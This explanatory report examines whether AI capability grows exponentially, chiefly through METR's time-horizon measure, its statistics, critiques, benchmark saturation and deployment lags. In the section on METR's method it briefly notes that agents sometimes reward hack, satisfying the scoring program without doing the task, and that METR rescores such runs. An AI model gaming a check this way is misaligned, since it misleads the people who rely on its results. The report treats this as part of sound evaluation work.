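# Is AI progress exponential, and is it shortening the time from research to real-world use?

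## What does the claim say, and which parts can be tested separately?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as writing, programming, translation and mathematical proof. Since the early 2020s, its best-known products have been large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Many people now believe that the ability of these systems grows exponentially, and that the time between a research breakthrough and its real-world use is therefore shrinking. Many also believe that laws and institutions are falling further behind.

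*30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) states the popular view in a heading: "We are living in an exponential". Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, counted eight doublings in the amount of human work that an AI could finish from a single instruction between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the spring of 2026. Some months earlier, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick had written that institutions move at the speed of people or committees, and that "the gap only widens" for as long as the exponential lasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes two exponentials. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that model capability is one fast exponential, and that the spread of AI through the economy is another, which follows from the first and is quick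 but not instant.

### Models, training and benchmarks

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next fragment of text well, over trillions of fragments. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks. Developers use a rule to score each attempt, then adjust the parameters further to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

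A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) treats OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, as the first. The category isn't sharply defined. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that in the same few months developers were also giving models more computing power per answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, so that period's gains can't be credited to the written-out reasoning alone.

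Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. In 2026 they came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the parameters private. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail them by some months. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Mollick's eight doublings come from one benchmark measure, the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, devised. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

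### Four claims in one

The popular view combines four statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. The deployment lag, the time from a research result to routine use, is getting shorter.
3. The growth in capability is what shortens the lag.
4. Governance falls further behind as a result.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the models, in habits, organisations and law. They cite OpenAI's ChatGPT, where fewer than 1% of users used a reasoning model on any given day almost a year after the first one was released.

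The lag can also shrink without any improvement in capability, as the sequel to that episode illustrates. Use of reasoning models rose steeply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with an automatic switch that picked the reasoning mode for the user. This product change ended the wait, and it could have done so even with models no better than the old ones.

A shorter lag alongside rising capability also does not establish that one caused the other. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready because those people already own phones and have accounts. The time saved this way does not depend on how capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this quick release with the dial-up internet of the 1990s, which households joined gradually as computers and connections became cheaper. To support the causal claim, a researcher would have to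 compare products that reach users by the same route and find shorter waits where capability had grown faster.

Whether the statement about governance, a version of what scholars call the pacing problem, is true depends on how the gap is measured and how quickly AI is adopted. Suppose that the rules in force always fit the models of two years earlier, and that capability doubles every seven months. Today's models are then about 11 times ahead of the rules, and in ten years they will still be 11 times ahead. The gap stays constant in years and as a ratio, but the absolute difference in capability grows exponentially. Governance can also fall behind without exponential progress, if a mediocre system spreads through hospitals before anyone has written rules for it. The gap can narrow even while capability grows rapidly, if adoption is slow enough to leave legislators time.

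### Four growth curves

"Exponential" has a narrower meaning than "fast", though people often use the two as synonyms. The table compares exponential growth with other patterns of growth. In the formulas, t is time and y is the quantity that grows.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Adds the same amount, b, in each period |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/D) | Multiplies by the same factor in each period; doubles every D |
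| Superexponential (here hyperbolic) | y = b / (t₀ − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the last; y becomes infinite at time t₀ |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Almost exponential at first, steepest at time m when y is half of K, then levels off at the ceiling K |

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Superexponential growth bends upwards from that line, and a logistic curve bends below it. Mollick's figures illustrate exponential growth. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and eight doublings turn four minutes into 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. Adding four minutes eight times would give 36 minutes.

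Some argue that growth in the time horizon must eventually become superexponential. A system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how sharp the turn would be. In one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this turn moves the predicted arrival of fully automated programming between 2028 and 2050.

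Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4.3 months | 7 times | 330 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,000 times |

All three rows describe the same measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the trend since 2019 and 4.3 months for the trend since 2023. For the period since 2024, it gives 3.6 months on the older set of tasks and 89 days on the newer set, which is 17-fold growth per year. The unrounded doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, or about six and a half months, which raises annual growth from the table's 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold. Statistical uncertainty matters more than either the task set or rounding. METR's confidence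 interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or about eleven-fold to five-fold growth per year. People who quote very different rates of AI progress may therefore agree about the data and differ only over which years and tasks to count.

### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, so the practical question is how near the ceiling is. The early part of the curve gives almost no clue, because a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling K, starts out almost identical to the exponential y = K · e^(r(t − m)). The exponential divided by the logistic is 1 + e^(r(t − m)), which equals 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. The exponential is therefore only 1% higher when the logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, and 11% higher at 10%. It is twice as high at 50% and ten times as high at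 90%.

METR says that the error bars on a model's time horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A logistic curve could therefore reach half its ceiling before it fell further below the exponential than the usual uncertainty about a single model, though the bend would be visible sooner across several models. Growing from 10% to 50% of the ceiling would take only a little over three of the original doubling times, or about 14 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

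Ge and colleagues examined this possibility by fitting a logistic curve to METR's data on the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They found that the curve's steepest point, 6 June 2025, had already passed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects logistic fits, arguing that growth shows no sign of slowing and that small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

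Later measurements far exceeded the fitted curve's ceiling. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and METR measured the leading models on either side of that June date at 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3) and 138 minutes (GPT-5), so the ceiling should have been between three and five hours. By the spring of 2026, the leading model had reached about 17 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but this one would have to be more than three times too high for the true figure to be under five hours. The method was probably part of the problem, because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in raw time rather than in its logarithm, which gives the few longest horizons the most influence on the curve's shape.

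Their other argument does not depend on that date. They treat capability as the product of separate technologies, base models and reasoning, each following its own logistic curve. They prove that such a product keeps rising steeply until the last of its components passes its midpoint. Because one technology takes off as another levels off, the total can look like an unbroken exponential. On this view, the trend lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, which a good fit to past data cannot guarantee. Similarly, METR's point about unstable ceilings is a reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

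Adoption is easier to handle because it has a known ceiling of 100% of people or firms. According to *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, the economist Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that farmers' adoption of hybrid corn followed a logistic curve, and that farmers adopted it sooner in regions where the expected returns were higher.

### Capability has no natural unit

Capability has no unit like the acres used to count corn, and the choice of unit can determine the shape of the curve. A percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, however much the models improve. The time horizon has no upper limit, which is one reason METR adopted it.

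How much depends on the unit is clear from the statistics behind the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, start from a version of METR's method in which a model's chance p of completing a task depends on the human time t that the task takes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α rises by the same amount every year, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. The same test runs then give a straight line when measured as ability and an exponential when measured as horizon, and "capability" could equally well mean either. Epoch AI uses both kinds of scale. It analyses its capability index, a single score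 estimated from many benchmarks, without transforming it, but takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting anything to them.

Increasing the horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, re-estimated how hard METR's 228 software tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. They do not dispute that the horizon has risen exponentially, but they question what a given rise means. METR also cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates, since a system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person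 longer to fix.

"Capability grows exponentially" can be tested only if it specifies a measure, as in "the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks grows exponentially". Some facts are the same in any unit that keeps the models in the same order, such as the date when a model first reached a given level of performance.

### From research result to everyday use

Waiting times have a natural unit, but their start and end points need to be defined. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of new methods from innovation, the making of products that consumers and businesses can use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the next two steps as adoption, in which people, teams and firms choose to use those products, and diffusion, in which processes, organisations, laws and norms change to support them.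 In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool en masse.

For frontier AI, the sequence needs one more step near the start, because a developer usually has a working model internally before outsiders can use it. That gives the following intervals.

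| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | First publication or demonstration of the research result | First day on which outsiders can use a model or product that contains it |
| Adoption lag | That release | Routine use by a stated share of people or firms |
| Deployment lag | The research result | Routine use by that share |
| Wait for economic effect | Routine use | First measurable change in output, costs or employment |

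The internal model falls inside the release lag, and its date is often secret. Each step also needs its own kind of evidence, so a benchmark score for a method isn't evidence about the later steps. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches methods with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (which measure how much better or faster people work with AI than without it), early adoption with surveys, and the final adaptation with economic indicators.

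Whether the time from research to use appears to be shrinking can depend on which start and end points are chosen. Researchers were publishing on step-by-step reasoning in language models by 2022, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. That lag was about two years or more if counted from the early papers, but presumably much shorter if counted from the first model that OpenAI trained to reason in this way. The choice of endpoint matters just as much. Narayanan's slides cite an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, alongside another that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption had therefore already reached an endpoint of 40% of adults but was well short of one set at 10% of working hours.

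Comparisons over time are also biased if they average only completed adoptions, because recent technologies will look faster even if nothing has changed. A product released in 2025 can be counted by the end of 2026 only if its adoption took less than two years, while a product from 1995 has had three decades. A fair comparison has to include products that people have not yet adopted, and measure what share of each generation had reached the adoption threshold after the same number of months.

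## Is the length of task that AI can finish growing exponentially?

Most of the evidence for exponential growth in capability comes from METR's time horizon. On METR's software tasks, the horizon has grown exponentially or faster since 2019, and no statistical criticism has yet overturned that finding. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend and could often be off by a factor of two or more. A horizon of several days is also harder to interpret than a horizon of one hour.

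### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Models were improving quickly on benchmarks, but it was hard to tell what a given score meant outside the test. Kwa and colleagues therefore converted scores into human working time.

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to do each task as fast as they can. The tasks take from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and a computer program can check the results. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours).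 According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set had no usable timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then tests AI agents. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, read the output and try again. METR makes six independent runs of each task, or roughly 1,000 runs per model. Staff then look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing what the task asked, and rescore those runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

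METR then fits the logistic curve from the previous section, in which α is the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls off with task length. Solving it for the length at which the chance of success is q gives the horizon at that rate, h_q:

log₂ h_q = (α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β

Here log is the natural logarithm. At 50% the term log(q / (1 − q)) is zero. At 80% it is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). A small β means success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so the two horizons are far apart.

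Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date d and fits a straight line:

log₂ h₅₀ = a + d / D

D is the doubling time. Only this last step uses release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the earlier steps don't force the horizons to grow exponentially, so the straight line is an empirical finding. The line doesn't depend on the logistic curve either. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that many other curves of success against task length produce the same exponential trend.

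### A worked example

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's report on the model for an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long, a difference of 2.45 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 2.45 gives β ≈ 0.56.

With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e^(−0.56), or about 0.57. The odds are even at 137 minutes. At twice that length they are 0.57 to 1, a success rate of 36%, and at half that length the success rate is 64%. GPT-5's success rate therefore falls gradually around its horizon. On the fitted curve, it would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail a quarter of tasks lasting just over half an hour.

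High reliability therefore requires much shorter tasks. On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% figure also contains less independent information than it appears to, because the fitted curve has only two parameters, so performance on long tasks affects its shape at the short end. METR acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at its hardest tasks. Suppose GPT-5's successor had a 50% horizon of 160 minutes but a flatter slope (β = 0.45). Its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, six minutes shorter than GPT-5's, though it might be no worse at any short task.

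### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that the AI can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. An agent could also run for days on a task far beyond its horizon and fail.

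METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, since the people it times lack the background that regular staff would have. The task must also be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can be much higher or lower on any one of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All runs of a given model on a given task had the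 same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a statistical model that treated the runs as independent predicted about 60%. Someone whose agent fails a task near its horizon therefore can't count on a 50% chance of success on a second try.

### A constant failure rate

The logistic curve describes how success declines with task length but does not explain the decline. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, in an essay asking whether the success rates of AI agents have a half-life. Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps, that one serious mistake ruins it, and that an agent is equally likely to make such a mistake in every minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

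p = 2^(−t/h)

For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes, so the failure rate is about 0.5% per minute, or 26% per hour. The constant-failure-rate model has only one parameter, so unlike the logistic curve, it predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. The table compares the two models for GPT-5.

| | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 min | 137 min |
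| 80% horizon | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% horizon | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% horizon | 0.5 min | 2 min |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 9% |

The slope of the logistic curve comes from METR's 25-minute figure, so that entry is not a prediction. Ord's formula gives 44 minutes, which is too high. It also overestimates the figure for OpenAI's earlier model o3, giving 30 minutes against METR's 20. Both models failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

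Differences between tasks could explain the gap. If some tasks have a higher failure rate than others, agents fail many of those early, while the tasks with a low failure rate keep the success rate up at greater lengths. The combined curve then falls faster at first and more slowly later, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which fits this account. Ord's model may therefore describe a single type of work better than it describes METR's whole collection.

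*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both forms on a different set of problems, from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The two forms ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of form therefore matters little for the trend in 50% horizons, but it matters a great deal for anyone who needs 99% reliability.

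In Ord's model, the horizon doubles each time the failure rate halves. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail at a rate of 1.7% per hour of human work, compared with 26% for GPT-5. On this view, exponential growth in the horizon can continue for as long as developers can keep halving the rate of serious mistakes.

### The measurements so far

The seven-month doubling time comes from the original paper, which covered models from 2019 onwards. Kwa and colleagues also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, though they had only six data points. By August 2025 there was more evidence of a speed-up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with about 210 days historically.

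In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. It also made new estimates for 14 models.

| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 tasks (95% interval) | 50% horizon, 2026 tasks (95% interval) |
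|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends measure slightly different things. The testing software also changed at the same time. This had a smaller effect than the new tasks, but it noticeably changed the estimates for some models. On the same old tasks, o3's estimate fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

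Soon afterwards the task set started to become too easy for the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the lower end of which is no higher than the best estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, puts more weight on a simpler count of the long tasks solved. The set had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

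The intervals widen because estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, only a handful of failures determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and small changes in the analysis can move that point substantially. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that stops fitted parameters from taking extreme values, had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the 17-hour horizon, and the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

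METR responded with a set of longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives METR's results for public models on tasks relevant to AI research. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no uncertainty interval for either figure and adds that most human times in the new set are estimates. METR's update also included some tests of judgment, on which models did worse.

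A rough calculation suggests that the new figure continues the earlier trend. Going from 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would end in early October 2026. It is less clear whether the pace has changed. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that METR estimated in January for the period since 2023, but longer than its 89 days for the period since 2024. These figures cover different tasks and periods, so they can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, forecast that growth would fall back from about tenfold a year to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

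### Does an exponential fit better than other curves?

METR prefers an exponential trend to the logistic curve discussed earlier. An exponential also fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did.

A curve that fits the past may still predict badly, so later models allow a harder test. This test draws each curve through two points from METR's 2026 table, GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 at 214 minutes in August 2025, and extends it to February 2026.

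| Curve through GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4.3 hours |
| Exponential | 8.4 hours |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite since late August 2025 |
| Measured, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The linear forecast is below the whole interval. The hyperbolic forecast reaches infinity about two weeks after GPT-5's release, which did not happen. Only the exponential forecast lies within the interval, though below the best estimate. A fit to two points is crude, but that alone does not explain the large errors of the other two curves.

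This test does not rule out gentler superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes, say, 5% less time than the last. The fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four could come from such a curve or from two exponentials, a slow one until about 2023 or 2024 and a faster one since. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on other measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. A single exponential with a seven-month doubling time now fits the record poorly, because it would have taken Opus 4.5's horizon only to about 17 or 18 hours by November 2026.

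METR's data are not enough to choose between the remaining candidates. In a February 2026 forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the January 2026 data. The curves were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fit, and they were similar for past dates but diverged sharply for future ones. METR's chart is therefore good evidence that growth has been at least exponential so far, but much weaker evidence about what the horizon will be in 2028.

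Forecasters have struggled to predict the horizon even within a single year. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is well above the first forecast's central estimate and well below the second forecast.

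### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined what happens if those estimates are wrong. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or from an expert's guess. Including this uncertainty in the calculation of the horizons and the trend made the confidence intervals for individual models 14% wider. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because failures are a sign that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

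ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of a systematic error, in which the recorded times are all too short or all too long by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. This shifts every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the same error applied to a 40-hour horizon, the true figure could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

If every estimate of how long humans take is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is also wrong by c. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the trend line up or down by log₂ c without changing its slope, so we can know the growth rate fairly well even if we know the current level poorly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

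An error that grows with task length, however, changes the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the easy ones, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

Guessed times for the longest tasks could cause the opposite error, making recent growth look faster than it is. If METR's times are right up to about five hours, but a task listed at 40 hours would really take a person 20, then the growth since Claude Opus 4.5 would be 1.9 doublings instead of 2.9, and the doubling time would be 5.5 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler's reassuring result is about a trend over several years that includes many tasks with measured times. It is less reassuring about the newest part of the curve, where almost all the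 growth has been among tasks that few people have been timed on.

### Do equal steps on the chart mean equal progress?

Tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as the previous section noted. Nguyen and Fithian found this by replacing METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Outside the flat stretch, the fitted f is close to a straight line. To test whether the curve's extra flexibility improved predictions, the researchers divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, left out one group at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the advantage was small for most individual models.

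The correction changes the estimates most for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and moves some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the flat stretch affects conclusions about the GPT-4 era more than conclusions about 2026.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α. After they rescaled it, the values were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation measure (R²) of 0.996. METR's straight line is therefore very nearly a chart of ability rising at a steady rate. Even if the conversion into minutes is unreliable, ability still rises steadily, with no sign of levelling off.

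Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that "exponential" makes sense only on a scale where every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. This is a sound objection to saying that AI becomes twice as capable every few months, but not to claims about the length of task that AI can finish, which is measured in minutes.

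The same relationship may not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond about 30 hours. If tasks of one to four weeks were all about equally hard for AI, as tasks of two to 30 minutes were, the horizon would pass through that range quickly with little improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply over some range, the horizon would grow slowly there even if the models improved a lot.

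Outside software, the link between how long a task takes people and whether AI can complete it can be much weaker. METR found little correlation for tasks that involve understanding video, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on AI companies' own internal work are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

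### Tasks that take weeks

A further problem appears as horizons approach weeks, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a single bug, is almost impossible to split between people, since each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a team can split a month-long software project into parts, write down how they fit together and work on several at once. Very long projects may consist largely of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

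Horizons would then jump from a couple of weeks to something close to unlimited, which is a more specific version of the argument for superexponential growth. Cotra doubts the approach will work completely, because splitting a project cleanly is itself difficult. Dividing six months of work so precisely that nobody needs to see the whole might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and persistent enough to keep far more detailed plans and records than human teams do, and Cotra thinks the approach could succeed for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

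One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but a well-organised team three weeks would then count as a three-week task. Under that definition, the horizon could grow more slowly than it does now even if models improved at the same rate, because extra work that a team could do in parallel would no longer make a task longer.

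## Do benchmark scores and combined indices show the same trend?

METR's time horizon depends on one collection of software tasks. Public benchmarks measure progress more broadly, in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Scores on each benchmark flatten as they near 100%, but an index that combines many of them, from the research group Epoch AI, has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, more than twice as fast as before. Steady growth in ability produces both patterns.

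### Why every benchmark score traces an S-curve

A model scores near zero on a test that is far too hard for it, or near the guessing rate if the questions are multiple-choice. The score climbs fastest when the model can answer about half the questions, and slows once only the hardest remain. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the expected score and θ is the model's ability. The test's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the expected score is 50%, and its discrimination, a, is how steeply the expected score rises with ability.

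If ability rises by the same amount every year, a plot of score against date is also an S-curve. Near 100%, the error rate is more informative than the score. Halving the error rate takes roughly the same gain in ability each time, so going from 98% to 99% is about as large an improvement as going from 96% to 98%. Faulty questions eventually make this measure unreliable too, because a model that answers every sound question correctly can still lose marks on the faulty ones.

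### Do tests saturate sooner than they used to?

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The table gives four well-known cases, with a test counted as saturated once a leading model scores above 90%. The scores for the last two tests come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | Published | Score above 90% | Time taken, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
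| MATH (competition problems) | March 2021 | o1, September 2024: 94.8% on a sample of 500 problems | 42 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: 91.9% | 24 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 98% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive games) | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 99.9% | 6 months |

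The times are upper limits, because another model may have passed 90% earlier. Most of the rise on FrontierMath came in a few months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, compared with less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 at the start of the year. The 88% is from a second version of the test, and the Opus 4.5 score may be from the first.

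One possible explanation for the shorter times is that newer tests start closer to what models can already do. GPQA fits this explanation, since a system built on GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and guessing would score 25%. ARC-AGI-3 fits less well. Leading models scored below 1% at its launch, lower than the best model's 7% on MATH in 2021, but ARC-AGI-3 saturated much sooner than MATH.

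However, a low first score does not prove that models are far from solving a test. On the logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% takes an ability gain of 4.4/a, where a is the test's discrimination, so a small gain is enough when discrimination is high. Scores can jump this way if most of the questions depend on a single skill that models lack.

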